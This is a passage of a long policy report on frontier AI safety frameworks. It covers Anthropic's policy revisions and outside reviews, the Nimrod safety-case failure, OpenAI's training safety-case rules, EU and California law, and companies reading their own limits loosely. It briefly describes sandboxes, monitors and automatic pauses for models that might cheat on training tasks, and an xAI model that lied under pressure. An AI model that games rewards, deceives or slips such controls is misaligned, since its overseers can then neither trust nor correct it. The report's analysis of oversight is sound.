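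Under one reading of the sentence, Anthropic would cross the threshold when AI made its researchers twice as productive, while under the other AI would have to make them roughly ten times as productive. The second figure comes from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, doubling the labour speeds up discoveries by only about 1.4 times (√2), so doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour. Some progress also comes from larger computers rather than discoveries, and ideas get harder to find. After allowing for both, Cotra guesses that sustaining a doubled pace of progress would now require AI to speed up researchers about tenfold.

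Anthropic added a worked example to prevent further confusion. If computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the total improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Another problem had come up by July. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace from what it would have been, but a graph of progress shows no change. Anthropic decided in version 3.4 that this would not count towards the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. Progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI gave much help. It also has to be plausible that automation accounts for much of the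 increase. A model can also reach the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Applying the threshold

In August, Anthropic said it did not think it had reached the threshold, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Version 3.4 was still the latest version of the policy at that time.

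The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the confidential evidence, went further and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra based this on comparing the policy's wording with METR's findings that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted.

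On 9 November, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it told US financial regulators that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

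The two statements show another gap in the policy's wording. The policy requires a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has now said that the company has met the threshold but its newest model has not, so a literal reader could argue that Anthropic does not yet have to get a review. A reader who knew the rationale would probably not wait for a model to qualify, because the review lets outsiders check reasoning that the public cannot see, and the need for that grows as progress accelerates.

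### Weak science or strong rivals

Anthropic gives two main explanations for loosening its policy. The first is that the science of testing could not support fixed rules. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

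The second explanation is competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Some safeguards may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be providing such help by now, but they have moved slowly.

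The explanations fit different changes. The weakness of the science explains the 2024 revision well, when Anthropic dropped the fixed tests and the buffer but kept its promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It does not fully explain version 3.0, in which Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can still hold it back until it knows more, as the 2024 revision required. Anthropic's main reason for no longer committing to this is the disadvantage of waiting while rivals continue.

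That reasoning is coherent, but a company that only wanted to keep selling its models could make the same argument. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and others race ahead, had not yet happened.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, had been pushing for the change for about a year. He felt some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The three-month interval is a clear example, although Anthropic had corrected it in 2024. Karnofsky denied that the rewrite was a response to high risk from current models or to a sudden realisation that strong regulation was unlikely. He hoped other companies would make similar changes.

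GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. An impossible rule can also weaken other rules, because staff who see managers ignore it may take the rest less seriously. GovAI's point also matters for companies that imitate Anthropic, since 11 others have similar frameworks. A company that copied the first version of the policy would have copied a sixfold buffer that Anthropic's own specialists could not reliably calculate.

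Critics worry about a company judging its own arguments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, with one heading in the latter describing the rules as "Serious But Not Literal". He says Anthropic in effect conceded several objections in the August report but left its conclusions unchanged. This is a weakness of replacing tests with arguments. A failed test used to trigger stronger safeguards, but now a flaw in the argument changes the outcome only if the company decides that it matters enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make that decision, although the board and an independent trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

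Competition can push companies to raise their standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He says those companies then tend to become more interested in the practices. He also argues that AI development now needs to slow down, though not stop. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic is drafting a policy framework on the speed of development.

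On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had made clear in version 3.1 of the policy that it could pause even when not required to. The pause is good evidence that a company can hold models back without a fixed rule, even under strong competition. But a company's leaders can end a voluntary pause when they choose, and employees and outsiders cannot hold the company to it as they could to a promise.

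### Whether Mythos Preview met the policy

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how hard it has become to tell whether Anthropic has complied with its policy. Shortly before the release, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little risk. The review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it could not show whether the argument was adequate for Mythos Preview.

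The case that the release complied with the policy is mostly procedural. Version 3 let Anthropic decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic published an analysis of the new model's risks. Critics could still object that the release defeated the policy's purpose. If Anthropic replaced fixed safeguards with strong arguments, then a weak argument should count as a breach, and METR had judged an important argument inadequate. Anthropic's own doubts in April about its standard of rigour strengthen this objection.

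Anthropic has the better case on the wording alone, because version 3 gave it so much discretion, but that is little evidence that the release was safe. In this dispute, people can agree on everything Anthropic did and still disagree about whether it complied, whereas a dispute under the original policy might have been about whether Anthropic had run a required test or installed a required safeguard.

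### The annual review

Version 3.4 still contains many numerical requirements, but most now concern reporting. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they were no more than 30 days earlier. It must give at least 200 employees an unredacted copy and update the board quarterly on any reports that staff have broken the policy.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the main procedures. Anthropic says the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An ordinary auditor could do much of this work, using dates, emails and interviews to find out whether a report came out two months late or managers ignored an employee's complaint. Such findings would be useful because a company that skips simple steps under pressure may also be neglecting things that are harder to see.

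The same auditor could find Anthropic fully compliant even if the company's safety argument was wrong. Of the four shortfalls in 2024, this kind of review would most easily catch the late tests. It would probably miss the poor elicitation, because the policy no longer includes a figure for an auditor to check.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February, did not consider the platforms that paid contractors use to chat with its models and rate the answers. Anthropic had run 133 million of these chats without its filters against bioweapons requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. An auditor could have confirmed that the report included every required section, but would have needed to know about the platforms to notice the omission.

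In April, an outside tip exposed another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work, and the flaw remained exploitable for several weeks. Checking whether Anthropic published its reports on time would not have revealed this either.

Anthropic leaves judging the quality of its arguments to separate external reviewers, who must have experience testing for dangerous abilities, know how such tests can mislead, and have no financial interest in the company. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds up, and whether Anthropic removed too much from the public version. Such reviewers can raise objections that a check of dates and signatures would not. METR, for example, challenged Anthropic's reasoning in the February report and its confidence about the threshold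 in the August one.

Even expert reviewers depend on what the company lets them see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, though it removed nothing. Anthropic gave METR much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list some of what was missing, but other specialists cannot check most of the evidence behind those conclusions.

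## Safety cases and the Nimrod aircraft

When Anthropic replaced fixed tests with written arguments, it moved closer to the safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. People can tick off a checklist without thinking, but arguing that a system is safe seems to require understanding it. The Royal Air Force (RAF) completed a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2005. In 2006, a hazard listed in that safety case started a fire on a Nimrod, and everyone aboard died.

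### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

Suppose an online pharmacy wants an AI agent to answer customers' messages and place their orders. An overdose of paracetamol can be fatal, so the pharmacy has to show that nobody can talk the agent into selling too much. It starts by claiming that no customer can buy more than 32 tablets a week through the agent. As evidence, its engineers have the agent place 1,000 orders that would break the limit, and the pharmacy's ordering software rejects them all.

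The pharmacy also needs an argument that connects this evidence to the claim. The agent can sell tablets only through the ordering software, which blocks any order that would take an account above 32 tablets that week, so even a customer who fools the agent cannot get the extra tablets. Finally, the pharmacy lists its assumptions, including that each customer has only one account. If that is false, a customer with three accounts can buy 96 tablets a week, even though the software works as designed and every test result is genuine.

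In a full safety case, engineers split the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They often draw the result as a branching chart, using a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. The document comes out of a longer process, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as running from the start of development until the system goes out of use. Engineers look for hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, reduce the risks and keep watching them. If the pharmacy later let people order for their relatives, it would have to reopen its safety case.

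A checklist might also have told the pharmacy to test its limit on orders, and the engineers would have run the same 1,000 tests. Writing an argument gives them a better chance of noticing that a customer could have a second account, because they have to explain how the test result protects a customer. But if nobody thinks of second accounts, the document will omit the assumption that each customer has only one, and it will still look complete.

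### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in the air during a mission over Afghanistan when fuel reached a hot pipe and ignited. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent investigation, and the British government published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

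Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. The danger came from design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, years before work on the safety case began in 2001. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of that work, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

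BAE left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, which covered a fire caused by the hot pipe, carried both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

The customer and the adviser could have found this out by reading the reports. But the ministry's team did not read them carefully, and it had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision. QinetiQ sent somebody poorly briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the work was still going on, part of the same hot-air system had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should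 have been a "wake up call".

### Why nobody did the thinking

Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights the review's description of the work as "archaeological". The people who prepared the safety case dug out old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, rather than looking for ways it was unsafe.

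A fleet with a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year has about a 55% chance of going 30 years without one (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55), so 30 years without a fatal fire is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Nimrod's past record was also a poor guide to its future risk, because the aircraft were ageing and the RAF had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s. Haddon-Cave said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal.

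Splitting the work between three organisations made it easier for each to rely on the others. Anthropic and its contractor could rely on each other in a similar way, and neither checked that a test was offline. In the review's phrase, the ministry "outsourced its thinking". The ministry was also under pressure to cut costs, and its logistics organisation had a target of cutting them by 20% in five years. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft at RAF Kinloss in Scotland had no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

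BAE's engineers had the technical knowledge to analyse a fuel fire but rushed the job, so the Nimrod is not an example of beginners failing at a task for experts. A clerk without that knowledge could have caught the unfinished work by counting the hazards marked "Open" and refusing to sign, and software could have blocked the handover in the same way. Neither would have caught the next mistake, when the ministry's team gave H73 the wrong rating. From then on, the records showed H73 as dealt with, and only someone who understood the danger could have seen that the rating was absurd.

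Much of this was poor execution. The ministry's team did not follow its own safety plan, and QinetiQ broke the rules for signing off. But similar problems had appeared elsewhere, which suggests that the requirement to produce a safety case was partly to blame. An organisation can meet that requirement with a document even if nobody has done the analysis. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had heard that railway companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases, mainly to satisfy the regulations. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

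Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible because the hazard was already on the list, but he was judging one aircraft in hindsight. Nobody knows how many careless safety cases were written for systems that never fail, or how many accidents careful ones have prevented. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety engineering, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases, although many industries now use them.

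### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted the military to keep safety cases but stop buying them from industry. Each type of aircraft would have one safety case, kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role in writing it. He wanted it to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He also proposed renaming it the "Risk Case", to remind writers that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety.

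Haddon-Cave still supported the method, calling it "invaluable" in the 2017 speech, but warned about how people present it. Some of the charts Haddon-Cave had seen were yards long, and "there is a false comfort in complexity". Haddon-Cave also listed seven traps described by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. One is the "apologetic" safety case, whose writers admit that something does not work as intended but explain why this is acceptable, because redesigning it would cost too much.

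Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered the new name, "risk case", and rejected it. The Ministry's current manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still gives guidance on writing safety cases and has a chapter on common pitfalls, including those from the Nimrod. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors an appendix listing the Nimrod shortcomings and traps.

The lessons of the Nimrod safety case, a thoughtless paper exercise, have been turned into lists. An inspector can easily check some items, such as whether maintenance crews helped to write a case or whether anybody has opened it in the past year. Spotting an apologetic safety case is much harder, because the inspector has to know whether the excuse is a good one.

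Writing the safety case in-house is also harder for a small AI company than it was for the RAF, which had crews and engineers with years of experience of the Nimrod. The company's staff know their product but may never have analysed a hazard, while a consultant may have the opposite problem. Filling in a template from the internet also outsources the thinking, so a company with no safety specialist would probably do better to hire one to work alongside its staff and question them.

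### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, during the pause that followed its second containment failure. It believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes matching the thoroughness of safety cases in other dangerous industries as an "aspirational north star". It admits that AI cases will be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of ability, but it still wants to codify its practices.

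Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a safety case must cover how training avoids teaching the model to misbehave, how the sandbox contains it, and how monitors watch it. For example, AI agents look for flawed training tasks that would let the model get high scores by cheating. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

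Once the training team has written its case, another member of staff writes a "dissent report" that critiques the argument and separately estimates the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. A senior leader is directly responsible for the case, and this counts in their performance review. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on the case.

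These rules address several of the Nimrod's problems. QinetiQ could approve the case without writing down any objections of its own, whereas OpenAI's dissenter has to write something others can read. An automatic pause also works when staff are busy or complacent. But QinetiQ already had the power to object and did not use it. A dissenter who works for the same company may not want to delay colleagues, and after 20 harmless runs the reports could become as routine as the Nimrod paperwork. Performance reviews could encourage leaders either to look for problems or to produce a tidy document. OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines internally when it published them, so they had no track record.

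The procedural rules are the easiest to write down. Another developer could copy the dissent report, the vetoes and the deadline for alerts in an afternoon, but not the judgement needed to decide whether a sandbox is strong enough for a particular model. The dissenter is supposed to challenge that decision.

### How far AI is from aviation

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the aircraft safety process that OpenAI would have to match. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first people to propose structured safety cases. In this process, engineers list hazards, such as the nose dropping without a command, and write requirements to prevent each one. They check that the requirements cover every hazard, then verify that the finished system meets the requirements.

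According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed at the final verification. They trace the failures to the requirements and the analysis behind them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading, a danger the engineers had not dealt with properly. In this report's terms, aviation has largely solved execution failure in this part of its work, and the remaining failures are mostly design failures. Bloomfield and Rushby say that analysing hazards takes human skill and experience, although software can do some of the checks on written requirements.

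AI developers have trouble with both parts. Nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, so verifying it is hard. The company that trains a general-purpose model also doesn't know where its customers will use it, so it can't easily list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications will have to do that analysis. Yet the influential *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for safety cases only from developers of the most advanced models, not from these downstream companies. The teams with the least safety expertise would then do some of the most difficult work without anyone asking to see it.

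Testing cannot make up for a lack of understanding when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Aviation engineers try to make catastrophic failures so rare that they expect none in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type, which they usually take to mean about one per billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a failure (−ln 0.05 ÷ 10⁻⁹), or one aircraft flying continuously for more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead combine tests with detailed knowledge of how each part behaves and can fail.

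Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of safety cases for advanced AI. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Most of the AI work they examined focuses on release, and argues that a model is safe because its developer could not find a problem. OpenAI's guidelines, which came out later, partly address this by requiring a safety case before training starts or continues.

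They also found a gap in a template from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The template gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but omits the argument connecting the two, which would have to explain why a model that fails the tests could not help a real attacker. Without that argument, a reader might not think to ask how many times the team tried each task.

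Feakins and colleagues particularly object to a suggestion by Joshua Clymer and colleagues that regulators could turn successful safety arguments into hard standards. They think this defeats the purpose of a safety case, which is to fit the argument to a specific system and keep revising it. Their objection is a good reason for OpenAI to be careful about what it codifies. Requiring somebody to write a dissent report could stay useful for years, whereas a rule that a certain test score proves safety could be out of date with the next model.

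Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, doubts that the methods of high-reliability engineering carry over easily to human-level AI. Engineers at such a firm know exactly what a part has to do. A sensor might have to report a measurement every few milliseconds, within stated error limits. Nobody could write a comparable specification for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, because its owners would be relying on it for ideas they had not had. Byrnes still hopes that developers will eventually have strong reasons to expect such a system to behave well, and will have them before they switch it on.

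Feakins and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that the novelty of AI does not stop developers from using established methods to identify and manage hazards. The two views are compatible for much of today's AI. The pharmacy can state exactly how many tablets its agent may sell, even if it can't specify a good answer to every message. It can then enforce the limit with ordinary software that engineers know how to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of protection a "guard" and found no mention of it in the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024. A guard is less useful when an AI's job is too open-ended for anyone to list what it must never do.

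### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence for what one already thinks. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to say so. Suppose three of the pharmacy's 1,000 test orders had gone through. An engineer writing a safety case might attribute them to a fault in the test, while one trying to prove the agent dangerous would want to know how they got through. Leveson therefore wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

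The Nimrod fits this objection well, and Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about military safety cases in general. The usual reply is that people use the method badly. York's safety engineers told Haddon-Cave that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", since no system is absolutely safe, and should identify where controls are still inadequate. Habli and colleagues dismiss some criticisms of safety cases but call others plausible. They also admit that there is little evidence that safety cases help, which makes Leveson's concern hard to reject.

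Dropping safety cases would not remove the bias, however. A team that wants to release its model can also choose easy tests or stop testing early, and a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that safety cases worsen developers' thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development.

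A more practical answer is to have someone else argue that the system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider such a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the military rejected risk cases and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. This disagreement is mostly about the name, because Haddon-Cave was renaming a single document, while Clymer and colleagues propose adding a second one. OpenAI's dissent report is close to their proposal, and should reduce confirmation bias if the dissenter has enough time and expertise and gets credit for finding a serious flaw.

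### Telling a sound case from a fluent one

A reviewer without technical knowledge can still find many bad safety cases by checking that each claim has evidence, that no hazard is still open, and that the authors have answered every objection. The Nimrod's safety case would have failed this review at its handover in 2004. But these checks would not catch a false assumption in a well-written case, and AI can now help anyone write such a case.

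Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) write in *Understanding safety engineering practice* that an auditor can measure whether a company met the requirements of a safety standard, but not whether it shared the standard's intent. They leave open whether a safe design comes from following the standard or from having engineers who "cared enough to deliver it". The standards rest largely on the judgement of the experts who wrote them, rather than on data about which steps prevent accidents.

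A reviewer has to know enough about the hazard to notice what is missing from the argument. For the pharmacy, that means knowing how people get round limits on buying medicines, which a pharmacist may understand better than a programmer. The reviewer also has to ask what each test would have shown if the claim were false. A reviewer who learned the job before models could recognise tests might still treat good behaviour in a test as strong evidence of safety.

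Kelly listed a shortage of people able to challenge a safety case as another of the seven traps. Organisations often have staff who can write a case but nobody who can find its flaws. Reviewers also need time to read the document and the authority to reject it. QinetiQ had technical expertise, but it didn't help while the reports went unread.

A reviewer can learn a lot by asking whoever wrote a safety case what discovery would make them withdraw its main claim. Someone who understands the pharmacy's case might say they would withdraw it if customers could open second accounts, and could explain how the company checks for this. Someone who had only filled in a template would probably say they would withdraw it if the tests failed.

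## Laws and pledges that spread the frameworks to other developers

Frontier safety frameworks began as policies that a few laboratories wrote for themselves. Since 2024, governments have pressed other developers to write them too, first through an international pledge and then through laws in the European Union and California. A company may now have a framework because a regulator requires one, even if nobody on its staff can explain what each part is for.

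### The case for common rules

Common rules let a developer read in an afternoon what took a leading laboratory years to work out. Stelling and colleagues point out that once one company commits to a safeguard, others have trouble calling it impractical. The leaders can also learn from newcomers. On 16 of the study's 65 criteria, the best commitment came from outside the five leading developers. NVIDIA, which mainly makes chips, promises regular safety drills, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, promises yearly external audits. Such companies may find bold promises easier to make, though, because they face less pressure to carry them out.

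A rule that binds every developer sets a minimum standard. Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for no longer promising to pause alone, and a shared rule would reduce the advantage a rival gains by being careless.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that American judges could also use voluntary AI standards to decide whether a developer was negligent. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Suppose a $50,000 test would cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 5% to 2%. The test would reduce the expected loss by $300,000 (0.03 × $10 million), so a developer would struggle to justify skipping it.

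The tugboat case is also a warning to companies that follow a standard without understanding it. Following common practice was no defence, so a developer might still be liable if the usual list of precautions left out a cheap and obvious one, and somebody has to check whether the list is good enough. Kierans and colleagues also worry about box-ticking, and cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster that found people overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while formally complying with the rules.

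### What the pledge and the laws require

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since, according to METR. Each company promised to publish a framework that sets thresholds for severe risks and explains how the company will keep its models below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model that it could not keep below the thresholds. The companies choose their own thresholds, and nobody can fine them for breaking the pledge.

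The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Some of these criteria concern quality. For example, the framework's risk levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The code also requires elicitation that matches what a realistic attacker could do, and testers with relevant expertise. The expertise requirement comes closest to making understanding a legal duty, although a regulator can check a tester's qualifications more easily than their understanding of a particular hazard.

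California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and a court can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds and reduces catastrophic risks, but the company decides what the thresholds and safeguards are. According to National Law Review, smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as publishing a new model's release date and intended uses.

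Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 does not require red teaming or independent audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required reasonable safeguards and third-party auditing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

The difference between the two laws matters most for a developer that knows little about testing. Such a developer might publish a rule that it will have the model try each dangerous task once and treat the model as safe if it fails more than half of them. If the developer followed that rule, California would have little basis for objecting to the test, but the EU could object because a real attacker would try more than once. Neither law requires a framework from a start-up that fine-tunes a free model into a homework tutor.

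Companies' frameworks also contain different commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they set different thresholds and testing intervals, and that some call for deleting a model's weights while others call only for pausing development. A law that makes each company follow its own framework therefore requires the most from the companies that promised the most, which gives them a reason to promise less.

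### Grades for the documents

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul pledge had published a framework. The other eight included France's Mistral and the Chinese companies MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Two other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks between 34% for Anthropic and 8% for Cohere. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on several aspects of safety, including their frameworks. The two rankings are similar, though companies may think the institute's standard too harsh because it campaigns for stricter limits on AI.

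| Company | Score for written commitments, December 2025 | Panel's grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Alibaba | No framework | D− |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

According to the index, the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation in China rather than the companies' own choices. Mistral has signed the EU's code, so it may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework.

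Meta and xAI adopted frameworks later than the first developers, but they scored highest of all 12 companies for explaining how a model could lead to a catastrophe, at 41% and 31%. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated attack on a company network with good security, and its framework lists the abilities a model would need to carry it out. A reader therefore learns part of the reason for the rule as well as the rule. xAI, however, scored only 5% for its commitments to treat the risks it had described.

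G42 came third overall with 24%. SaferAI, which ran the study, had helped write G42's framework. This suggests that a newcomer can borrow expertise, but it could also mean that people who know the marking scheme write documents that score well on it.

Both possibilities remain open because Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality. A company could earn marks for setting a threshold that no model would ever reach, or for hiring an auditor who knows nothing about AI.

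*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* broke eight pledges from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple signed a year after the first companies and so had less time to comply. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

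A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its weights well without saying so, since describing its defences could help a thief. Some companies had also signed pledges that hardly applied to them, because they mostly do not develop models and have few weights to protect. The researchers recommend tailoring each commitment to the kind of company that makes it.

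### Companies that interpret their own rules

In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear limit. xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for a publication of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks such policies, replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own than in one that only chats. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. It is unclear from the score alone whether that model was more honest or xAI had trained it with the limit in mind.

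Google had promised to run new safety tests whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance", but Google decides what counts as "material". In February 2026 it released an updated version of its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the model it was supposedly based on. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's safety tests still applied, and later said it had run additional ones.

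OpenAI had a similar dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model could not work that way, but Gallagher notes that the company admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability. Without such a test, OpenAI's claim that the model lacked the ability was a poor reason to leave out the safeguards.

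### The Astra allegation

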